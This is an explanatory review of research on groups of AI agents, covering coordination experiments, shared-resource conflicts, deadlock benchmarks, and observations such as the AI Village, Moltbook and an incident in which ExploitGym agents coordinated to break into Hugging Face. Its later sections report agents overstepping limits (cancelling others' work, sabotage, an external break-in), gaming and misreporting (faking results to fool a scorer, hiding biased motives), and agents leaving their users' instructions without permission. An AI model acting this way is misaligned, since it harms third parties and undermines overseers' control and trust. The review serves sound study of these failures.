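Most of this advantage came from where the agents searched. The independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories, while the swarm could look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and about half of its findings came from outside the core. If only flaws in the core directories count, the swarm's token use rises to about 200,000 per flaw, which Anthropic considers comparable with that of the independent agents. The remaining difference is uncertain because one side had only 21 findings.

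The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so the independent agents' results would add only nine to the swarm's. Anthropic nevertheless calls the two methods largely complementary. Besides searching more places, agents in the swarm built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

The experiment shows that letting agents choose where to search helped, but not how much the forum helped. Measuring that would require comparing the swarm with agents that could also search anywhere but could not communicate.

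### Building a game

Anthropic also asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using a forum and a shared repository. One prompt told them to form teams. Another specified the teams, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers, and a third appointed one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and speeds that did not suit human players.

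The models differed more in how they worked together. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that agents merged by the end, and how much code they shared. An agent's code sharing is the average proportion of code that other agents wrote in the files it worked on, with more weight on files to which it contributed a larger share:

$$\text{code sharing} = \frac{\sum_f s_f\,(1 - s_f)}{\sum_f s_f}$$

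where *s_f* is the share of file *f* that the agent wrote. An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores 0.08. One that wrote a tenth of each of several files scores 0.9.

Agents built on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often worked on the same files, but their changes conflicted and they abandoned many of them. In swarms of 80 agents, those using Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those using Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both groups closed few. Agents built on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests but mostly stayed in their own files. Only agents built on Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

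Neither code sharing nor merge rate shows whether the software is good, since Sonnet 5's games were also poor. Low code sharing may not be a fault, because programmers often divide a project into separate files so they can work independently. A swarm can also raise its merge rate by proposing only small, safe changes.

### What separating the work solves

Opus 4.8's results suggest that newer models have partly avoided the coordination problem rather than solved it. In the game project, its agents merged most of their work by working in separate files. When Mediratta and colleagues gave the same model requests that affected the same code, a single agent succeeded on 62% of contradictory tasks, while a pair working unaware of each other succeeded on 16%.

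Avoiding the problem can still make sense, but the benefit may be small. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), a main agent could hand parts of a program to as many as 20 others. On randomly chosen tasks, this raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as using a single agent.

The gain was larger on hard tasks, though not always because of the division of labour. In one task, agents had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original for comparison. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests, and a team passed 77%. When Lyu and colleagues added an instruction to examine the original's behaviour first, a single agent passed 75% at a fraction of the team's cost. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% without that instruction, and a team scored only two points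 higher.

Teams also wrote code with more files and shorter functions. This seems to have helped on another task, where a single agent put nearly all its code in one file and the team did clearly better at equal cost. But dividing code this way can break a program whose parts depend closely on one another.

Giving each agent its own files prevents most merge conflicts, but not failures like the outdated price, which would occur even if the two agents had worked in different files. Geng and Neubig (2026) argue in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* that developers should consider how to integrate and check agents' parallel work, as well as how to keep it separate. In the price example, each agent's own tests could pass, and only a test of the merged program that looks up a price, changes it with the new function and looks it up again would reveal the mistake.

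## Trials in which agents serve different users or have conflicting goals

Agents that serve different users cannot always satisfy everyone. Paliskara and colleagues studied how groups of agents handle these conflicts in 77 scenarios across four settings. Researchers' agents shared a token budget, programmers' agents shared testing machines before a release, patients' agents shared a clinic's calendar, and personal assistants shared a group order or booking. Each agent had information about what its own user wanted, and nobody gave the agents a common goal.

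The study compared a coordinator that served all the users with two kinds of team, silent and peer-to-peer, in which each user had a separate agent. It used up to five models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Qwen3.8-max. The researchers chose requests that a single agent could easily handle, so differences between the arrangements should mostly reflect coordination.

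### A shared token budget

In the first setting, 4, 8 or 16 researchers had overnight jobs that together needed more tokens than the budget allowed. One of the 25 scenarios had these jobs:

| Researcher | Jobs | Tokens needed | What depends on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 separate product tests | 72 million | A launch decision on Monday |
| Viktor | 10 experiments, each adding less than the last | 54 million | The final version of a paper |
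| Omar | 40 routine tests | 72 million | An up-to-date dashboard |
| Rosa | A software build in two stages | 90 million | An experiment with no date yet |

The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. They all start automatically and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after a little over five hours if no agent intervenes. Each test or experiment takes 15 hours, so none would finish. A good plan would stop Omar's and Rosa's jobs immediately and run all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments, which together would use 99 million tokens. Every agent can see and stop any job, including other users' jobs.

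This explains why doing nothing lost so much value. Silent teams of Sonnet 5 agents achieved only 2% of the best possible value, peer-to-peer teams 12% and the coordinator 32%. With Opus 5, peer-to-peer teams achieved 30% and the coordinator 64%. The researchers' values for the jobs were somewhat arbitrary, but the coordinator won nearly the same number of scenarios when they tried 1,000 other sets of values that kept the jobs in the same order of priority.

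Many agents in large teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams' lower scores were associated with lower participation, later starts and especially using tokens on jobs that never finished. But the larger teams also faced different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole decline.

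Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models went to the other extreme, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because stopping almost any job early leaves more tokens for the rest. A high group score can therefore hide that an agent cancelled someone's work without asking. Sonnet 5 judged whether the owners had consented, and the researchers did not compare its judgements with people's.

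Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead to the Claude teams. The lead had no jobs of its own and could decide that some users would get nothing. It was told to settle on a plan early and spend tokens where they would do the most good. Every version of the lead improved the team's score, by 13 to 57 percentage points, even when it could only give advice. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value per token, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

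However, the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. It might have done equally well if it had also been free to rank by value, so the result does not show that a lead with separate agents is better than one agent. The Sonnet 5 results are also less certain because model provider errors removed more than half the runs in some conditions with a lead.

### A queue before a release

In the second setting, four users each wanted a bug fix in the next release of a program. A fix could be merged only after passing automatic tests, which ran on one or two shared machines. In the hardest of the three scenarios, testing all four fixes took 130 minutes on a single machine, but the release closed after 105. The best plan was to drop a minor fix to how web links are displayed and merge the other three, one of which closed a security hole.

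Averaged over the three scenarios, peer-to-peer teams merged 81% of the best achievable value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinator. Teams rarely merged fixes in order of importance. The table shows how several changes affected results in the hardest scenario.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 65% | 55% |
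| Team with a lead that has no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team with written rules for agreeing on an order | 81% | 58% |
| Agents know the release manager's order | 97% | 67% |
| Agents know the order and must drop the last fix | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and agents know the order | 45% | 67% |
| Lead and agents know the order, and the lead drops the last fix at once | 95% | 96% |

A lead without guidance made the result worse. Even knowing the order was not always enough, possibly because the owner of the last fix could still start its tests and use up machine time that the other fixes needed. When the lead ruled out the last fix immediately, both models did well, with an average of 97% over the three scenarios.

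The conditions with a stated order had only four or five runs per scenario, so small differences between them mean little. The coordinator also never received the order. The comparison still suggests that telling agents what matters most can be more useful than telling them to work it out. Instructions to rank fixes by value per minute of machine time rarely produced a clear improvement over the ordinary team.

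### Appointments at a full clinic

The clinic scenarios had 17 to 52 callers, and in the teams each caller had a separate agent. The calendar was full, so an agent had to move a routine appointment to book an urgent patient. A case counted as a success only if the urgent patient got an appointment before the deadline and the displaced patient got a new one.

In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin has just started an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect, so he needs a blood test the same day. In the version with assembled facts, he explains all this in one call. In the version with scattered facts, he only asks to move next week's routine test, and more than an hour later his daughter calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions his antibiotic. The table shows the success rates for both versions of the 12 medical situations.

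| Model | Assembled, coordinator | Assembled, team | Scattered, coordinator | Scattered, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

Scattering the facts hurt the GPT teams much more than it hurt their coordinators. Opus 5 teams did about equally badly in both versions, so lost information cannot be their main problem. In 80% of the scattered cases they missed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered an alternative, such as a waiting list or self-care advice. At least one agent had all the facts at some point in only 47% of the scattered cases that Sonnet 5 teams missed.

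The researchers selected scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80% success during development. This helped exclude tasks that were too hard for one agent, but it may also have favoured the coordinator in the final comparison.

#### Silent teams sometimes did better

Across both versions, silent teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for peer-to-peer teams in the same runs. Qwen's silent teams also did better, with 80.9% against 76.5%. Even without messages, the agents could all read the calendar and the notes on each patient's record, so messages could add less information than in the token-budget setting. Messages may also have distracted agents from booking. Sending one ended an agent's turn, so the agent could leave an urgent patient without an appointment while it waited for a colleague.

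Only GPT-5.6-terra did clearly worse without messages, at 63.4% compared with 66.6%. A technical fault could explain most of this difference. The software stopped running an agent after five empty replies in a row, and at least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients in the scattered scenarios called back an agent that was no longer running. None of them got an appointment in time. They make up about 3% of the total over both versions, close to the 3.2-point gap.

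#### Instructions to act

The most successful remedy in the clinic gave all agents three instructions:

- Do not offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller.
- Book the appointment before ending the call.

With these instructions, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The coordinators, which did not have these instructions, scored 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5. For Opus 5, two other sets of instructions worked about as well, although neither told agents to act on what other callers said. All three sets included the stricter rule about same-day visits, which probably mattered most. For Sonnet 5, replacing the instruction about other callers with one to look for an open slot only once lowered success to 82.9%. This fits the evidence that Sonnet 5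 agents more often lacked information.

### Group orders and bookings

In the 25 personal-assistant scenarios, 4, 8 or 16 users wanted a shared meal, restaurant reservation or trip, and one of them made a specific request that affected the others. In one example, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius has coeliac disease, but he has asked the group not to spend its budget on expensive certified gluten-free meals for him. Two gluten-free side dishes are enough. Honouring his request lets everyone eat for $91.90.

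The coordinator honoured the user's request in 88% of runs with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5. Peer-to-peer teams did so in 44% and 37%, and silent teams rarely did.

Agents usually sent the request to the right colleague, but it often arrived too late. A message appeared only at the start of the recipient's next turn, so an agent could place the order before seeing messages already sent to it. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of runs, but had it in context in only 47% to 67%. The final order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in context, compared with 19% to 36% when it was not.

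Agents also changed the order against the user's wishes, for example by removing an item the user had requested. This happened at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, and 519 times in one Sonnet 5 run. In more than half the Claude runs, another Claude model flagged agents' claims about people as unsupported. The study does not establish that either behaviour caused the poor results.

House rules that told agents to wait until everyone had chosen and not to change other people's items without agreement helped somewhat. The share of requests that teams honoured rose to 58% for Opus 5 and 61% for Sonnet 5. But in more than 90% of the cases where an agent worsened another user's order, it still did so before receiving any message from that user's agent.

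Paliskara and colleagues also reran failed team episodes with various changes. The table shows how many reruns honoured the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No agent can place the order with messages unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same check, plus notes on items and confirmation from each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

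Outcomes vary by chance, and nearly half of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when rerun without changes. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages therefore accounts for about 28 of the 73 percentage points of improvement.

### Why a lead helped only with some problems

In the token-budget setting, agents could see that there were too many jobs, but often no agent took responsibility for choosing between them, and the lead made that choice. In the group orders, the agent that opened the cart already had to decide when to check out, since the food-delivery service allowed no other agent to do so. Reserving checkout for a lead changed little, because the lead could still place the order before reading its messages.

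The two leads also had different jobs. The token lead was an additional agent told to weigh all the users' needs, while the order lead mainly had the exclusive right to confirm or cancel orders. An order lead told to collect everyone's requests before checking out might have done better, but Paliskara and colleagues did not test that version.

The right remedy therefore depends on why the group fails. An agent that has not read a message needs a pause before it acts, but one that knows a patient is urgent and still books the appointment for next week needs a different instruction. Neither change would determine whose bug fix to drop. All these remedies require someone who can set rules for agents that belong to different users, and a shared workspace may have no such person.

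### When users cannot pool their information

The coordinator had the advantage of seeing information that many real users would not want to share with it. In the dinner example, it could read notes about every user's health. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* points out that an agent serving several people has to handle private information, different roles and conflicting objectives. Paliskara and colleagues measured how well the coordinator served the group, but not how well it kept users' information private from one another.

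In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five agents, each with a calendar the others could not see, had to arrange five meetings with three participants each. They could move existing appointments, but moving some carried a larger penalty than moving others. In groups that mixed different models, agents scheduled 77% to 93% of the meetings they were supposed to attend, depending on the model and type of task.

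Sending more messages did not predict lower costs. Zou and colleagues also warn that an agent that stays silent to protect its user's privacy may withhold information the others need to divide the inconvenience fairly. GPT-5.4 Mini fit this pattern when appointments had different costs. It revealed relatively little about its calendar, caused the most unnecessary disruption and divided the burden least evenly.

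But Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less in the same tasks and caused the least unnecessary disruption, so revealing less did not always lead to more disruption. Part of the reason may be that this measure counts only meetings that agents arranged, and Llama arranged only 77% of its meetings. The study estimated what agents had revealed mainly by asking the other agents how their beliefs had changed, so it may have missed some leaks.

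### Deadlock when agents act at the same moment

Agents can also block one another when their goals are compatible, as when two shops' agents both need the same two vans, and each books one and waits for the other van. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this kind of deadlock with a classic computer science puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can get a second one.

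A run counted as a deadlock if the agents held all the forks but no agent had two, or if the group did not finish its meals within 30 steps. The agents could not exchange messages in the basic version.

| Agents | Deadlock when acting at once | Deadlock when taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
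| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

When agents acted at the same time, random choices did better than every model, though 20 runs are too few to distinguish GPT-5.2's result from the 13% for random choices. Taking turns eliminated deadlock for three of the five models. Claude and Grok still deadlocked because they waited too often. About 36% of Claude's actions in deadlocked runs were to wait, compared with 11% for Gemini.

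The main explanation is symmetry. As in the guessing game, identical agents tend to make the same choice, so something has to make their actions differ. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested several ways of doing this with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- One round of messages left the deadlock rate at 87%, but three rounds reduced it to 0%. With one round, agents could announce their plans but had no further chance to agree on who would change.
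- A fixed rule also reduced the rate to 0%. Even-numbered agents took the fork on their right first, and odd-numbered agents took the one on their left. Some neighbours then reached for the same fork, and the one that missed it waited with empty hands, which left its other fork free.
- An instruction to wait sometimes before picking up a fork worked too, but the agents ate less than half as often as with the fixed rule.
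- An instruction to predict the neighbours' actions reduced the rate to 5%. It also suggested waiting if everyone was likely to act at once, so prediction may not deserve all the credit.
- Remembering the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.

The fixed rule takes the least computation of these remedies, because three rounds of messages required four to five times as many calls to the model. But someone must number the agents in advance, which may be difficult when they belong to different users.

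Larger groups deadlocked less, with Gemini's rate falling from 90% with five agents to 10% with ten. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to a full deadlock being only one of many possible arrangements at a larger table. That seems insufficient on its own, because if five agents independently made the same choice 90% of the time, ten would still do so 81% of the time. The agents may have behaved differently because their instructions stated the size of the group, but the experiment did not test this.

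Newer evidence suggests that some models can resolve conflicts without negotiation. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to divide up goals and often chose the same one. With five of the seven models, the agents reached the same decision about how to resolve the conflict on the first attempt in more than 90% of cases. With every model, groups finished faster on average when the agents decided for themselves than when the lowest-numbered agent always got priority. But groups using either of the two Llama models were still slower than a simple program without a language model.

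### Agents with incompatible instructions

Breaking the symmetry solves a deadlock because every agent can eventually get what it needs, but it does not help when only one user can get what they asked for. Anthropic created such a conflict by telling three agents to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. In each run, all three agents used the same Claude model and had extensive control over the machine that ran the program. None knew about the others at first. Each run lasted up to four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

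The agents soon noticed something kept undoing their work, and they assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. With every model tested, they began to sabotage one another. They stopped each other's programs, disguised their own work to protect it and sometimes locked each other out.

The runs had four possible endings:

- By force, when one agent locked the others out.
- By withdrawal, when all but one agent gave up.
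- By truce, when all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- No settlement within the four hours.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, the agents settled within two hours.

Agents reached truces after realising that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs, they left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. Anthropic suspects that such a settlement requires agents to consider what the others want and how they will react. The older models' agents often failed to do this and kept escalating. Another requirement is the judgement to stop and ask a person when instructions conflict, which can be at odds with training agents to overcome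 obstacles on their own.

The 98% figure measures only how the conflicts ended. Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating, and in some runs they won by force, then undid this to agree on a truce. More capable agents can take forceful action faster, so a high truce rate does not mean they are safe to leave in charge of a shared machine. The experiment also used copies of one model, and agents built by different developers might find it harder to recognise one another's intentions.

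In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter by rewriting the program in their assigned languages and agreeing that the fastest version would win. In one case, the agent using Rust, a language known for its speed, proposed this contest because it expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but still favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to appear to choose them for that purpose. The other two agents lost and accepted the result.

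The contest ended the sabotage and produced a working program, but the losing agents had abandoned their users' instructions without permission. Those users might have chosen a slower language because their staff already knew it, which a speed test does not measure. Agents can therefore agree to end a conflict on terms their users would reject.

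## Observations of agents running outside controlled experiments

Anthropic stopped its three rival agents after four hours, but other groups of agents have run for days or months without a researcher planning what would happen next. Records of these groups can show how habits and mistakes build up, how models from different developers behave in one place, and what agents do with real email accounts, websites and servers.

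These records lack a comparison group and can be incomplete. In the most serious case below, agents falsified parts of the data. On public platforms, outsiders usually cannot see the instructions that each agent's owner writes, so agents whose behaviour looks spontaneous may be following them.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running public project by AI Digest, which tracks what AI systems can do. Kozobarich (2026) followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day and now has 27 running for eight hours a day. The agents use models from several developers. Each has its own computer, and they communicate by group chat, email and shared documents.

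The agents work on each goal for one to three weeks. They have opened online merchandise stores, tried to reduce global poverty and given one another therapy. They choose their own goals every few weeks. People intervene little. When the agents ran for 20 hours a week, the organisers typically sent an opening message and perhaps one to four more during the week, according to the AI Village blog.

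#### Sharing and repeating work

Some of the sharing was useful. In a gaming contest, agents announced which games they were beating, and others raised their scores by copying those choices. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* points out that this spoiled the contest but would have been welcome in a team with a common goal.

For another goal, the agents built a digital museum. Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 made 8. This is a simple division of labour, since the exhibits did not have to fit together. The difference between the two models also makes it hard to judge whether teamwork in the Village has improved, because newer models keep joining and get more done whether or not the group is better organised.

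The agents also repeat work that others have done. Kozobarich reports that they write guides for newcomers but do not direct newcomers to them, and record lessons they later have to rediscover. They can now search the Village's history, but this has not solved the problem. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents could leave written artefacts for others. The artefacts contributed to a shared memory only when later agents read and reused them.

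#### False shared beliefs

While the agents were organising an event, one built on OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The others agreed that the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours. In another week, described in AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), the agents wrote elaborate documentation of supposed computer bugs until an organiser told them most were user error. They then built some useful tools, including dashboards.

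The agents' memory system probably makes such errors last longer. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file if it is too long. After a few summaries, "I think the form was sent" can become "the form was sent". An agent can check its action log within a session, but a later session starts from the summary, and other agents may then rely on the claim.

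Agents can mistake another agent's past for their own. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a morning when Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to a question on its blog that it had "mentioned earlier". It was actually Opus 4.5 that had mentioned the question, which was on Opus's blog. Sonnet noticed something was wrong 13 minutes later, when it could not find the comment.

Some of the Village's own records are unreliable. For example, a language model wrote AI Digest's summary of an attempt to create a popular puzzle game, and the summary carries a warning that it may be inaccurate.

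### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, is far larger. It gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026, *Agents of Chaos*). A person creates an agent by supplying a file that describes its character, and the agent then posts in threads that others can read and answer. *Interaction-emergent risks in closed multi-agent systems* (Myers, 2026) reviews 35 papers based on an archive of 226,938 posts collected before Meta bought the forum in March 2026.

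*The Moltbook Illusion* found signs of human coordination in 54.8% of the agents on Moltbook, where people were officially allowed only to observe. It classified only 15.3% as autonomous and could not classify the remaining 29.9%. Other papers use the 54.8% figure but have not replicated it.

About 4% of agents wrote 51% of the propaganda posts. Activity in different communities rose and fell together (correlation 0.87), and Myers treats regular bursts of activity as a further sign of coordination. But timing alone is weak evidence that a person was directing the agents, because agent software can also activate them on a schedule.

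Researchers can't easily tell from an archive of posts whether agents influence one another or merely post side by side. If two agents express the same unusual opinion, one may have learned it from the other. But they may also run on the same model, which would make similar posts likely even without contact, or one person may have given both the same instructions. To establish influence, a researcher would need to know what each agent had read before it posted and what it would have written without reading it, and the archive contains neither.

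The same problem affects claims about norms. Myers suggests that agents on Moltbook reinforce one another's flattery, pick up one another's emotional tone and sometimes settle on a belief that is consistent within the group but false, which Myers calls "consensus hallucination". These patterns have been proposed but not established as norms. The invented contact list in the AI Village is a clearer example of consensus hallucination, because we know which agent made up the list and that the others accepted it.

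Myers argues that tests of single agents cannot detect consensus hallucination, because it arises only in groups. That may be too pessimistic, since Flint and colleagues predicted group biases from tests of single agents. But their method requires testing every possible memory, and nobody could list every memory a forum might produce.

### Two weeks with twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers knew who controlled each agent. They ran six agents in February 2026, each on its own virtual machine with storage, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents on one Discord server used Kimi K2.5, and two on another used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

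Most of the failures involved a person misleading an agent, but in some, agents passed unsafe practices to one another or spread libellous claims within their community. In other cases, agents shared knowledge or coordinated their response to a suspicious request, which Shapira and colleagues class as defensive behaviour. Communication between agents can therefore spread both bad practices and warnings.

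Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one example, and did not estimate how common they are. They also gave the agents unusually broad permissions and let strangers talk to them, against the advice of the software's developers.

The agents were less independent than the study's title might suggest. People started most of their actions, and the agents kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Technical faults explain part of this, because scheduled tasks often failed to run before an update during the study. Even after the update, though, the agents rarely planned work for themselves. Five months later, a much larger group of agents worked for days without human direction.

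### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

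On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same service to download software and left a request for ideas there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board.

The next morning, an agent with the same task and a larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began to assign work. METR estimates that the second agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it.

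On 11 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

#### A shared channel

The message board is the best-documented condition. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

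The board let agents do things that none could have done alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot learn how the answer is scored, but some agents arranged for scoring information to reach the board after they had submitted. It is less clear how much the cooperation helped overall. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination was a distraction.

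Agents also set up a board like this more than once. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving notes for one another during training in May. Rebuilding the download service in early July erased their messages, but agents still had a reason to look for another channel and had a new board within days.

Unlike the Moltbook archive, the records show how conventions spread on the board. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. Other agents then created mailboxes, and one of them looked at an existing mailbox before deciding in its reasoning to copy it. By 13 July, agents had used mailboxes for about 19,500 messages. They adopted the convention because it solved a practical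 problem, not because matching earned points, as it did in the naming game.

Other conventions worked less reliably. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work. When an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. Some agents ignored requests to pause or overwrote one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began to offer a way to verify their messages, but at least one agent acted on a verifiable message without checking it.

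#### A common obstacle

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board because they were stuck. Time also mattered, because agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. The two causes are hard to separate, since an agent that cannot solve its task also has more reason to keep working.

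The agents were partly mistaken about the obstacle they shared. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended weakness. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have just submitted the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer.

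This was a false shared belief, like the one about the contact list in the AI Village. It was harder to correct because it came from a real paper, and because an agent that submitted the flag would stop running before it could tell the others the result.

The agents also cooperated more than the experiments with social dilemmas would suggest. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, so each had a reason to let the others find one. METR did not notice such free-riding, and some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

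The agents may have had little to lose from these sacrifices. Many believed that they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, and recruiters used this to argue for sacrifice. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In CoopEval, by contrast, the agents had instructions to maximise their own points and still had points to lose.

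#### Peers' example

METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined it. Participation had been about 20% until one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The timing does not prove that the agents followed one another's example, because the successful break-in also made the attack more promising, so each agent could have decided separately to join. METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

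| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials for general use | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents expected the attack to help with the common obstacle, and far fewer mentioned helping others or following an assignment. But the researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and an agent may follow its peers without giving that as a reason.

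Not every agent joined the attack. OpenAI quotes one that called it "clearly unethical" and declined, and reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. However, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead.

#### Training to work with other agents

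OpenAI trains its models to delegate tasks to other agents and exchange information through an official tool. It believes the unauthorised communication began when models generalised from this training. According to its technical report, OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training also rewarded some of this behaviour.

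This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but there was no similar model without such training for comparison. METR did not investigate the question.

The evidence that training taught agents to defer to one another is weaker still. Some agents clearly did defer, but their cases do not show that training was the cause. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Deference also restrained an agent that asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

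#### Missing safeguards and gaps in the record

OpenAI ran the test without the instructions, monitoring and other safeguards that it uses for its public products. It later built another test to measure how likely a model is to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the software and instructions used for ChatGPT, this likelihood could fall by a factor of more than 100. The share of agents that joined the attack is therefore a poor guide to how agents behave in OpenAI's public products. But the size of the reduction is OpenAI's own estimate, and its technical report describes similar results as preliminary.

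METR's evidence has other weaknesses. The researchers could not run the main model themselves. They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents built on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and sometimes adopted an agent's perspective uncritically. At least 96 transcripts also contained results that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer. METR found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out others.

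### Whether safe agents make a safe group

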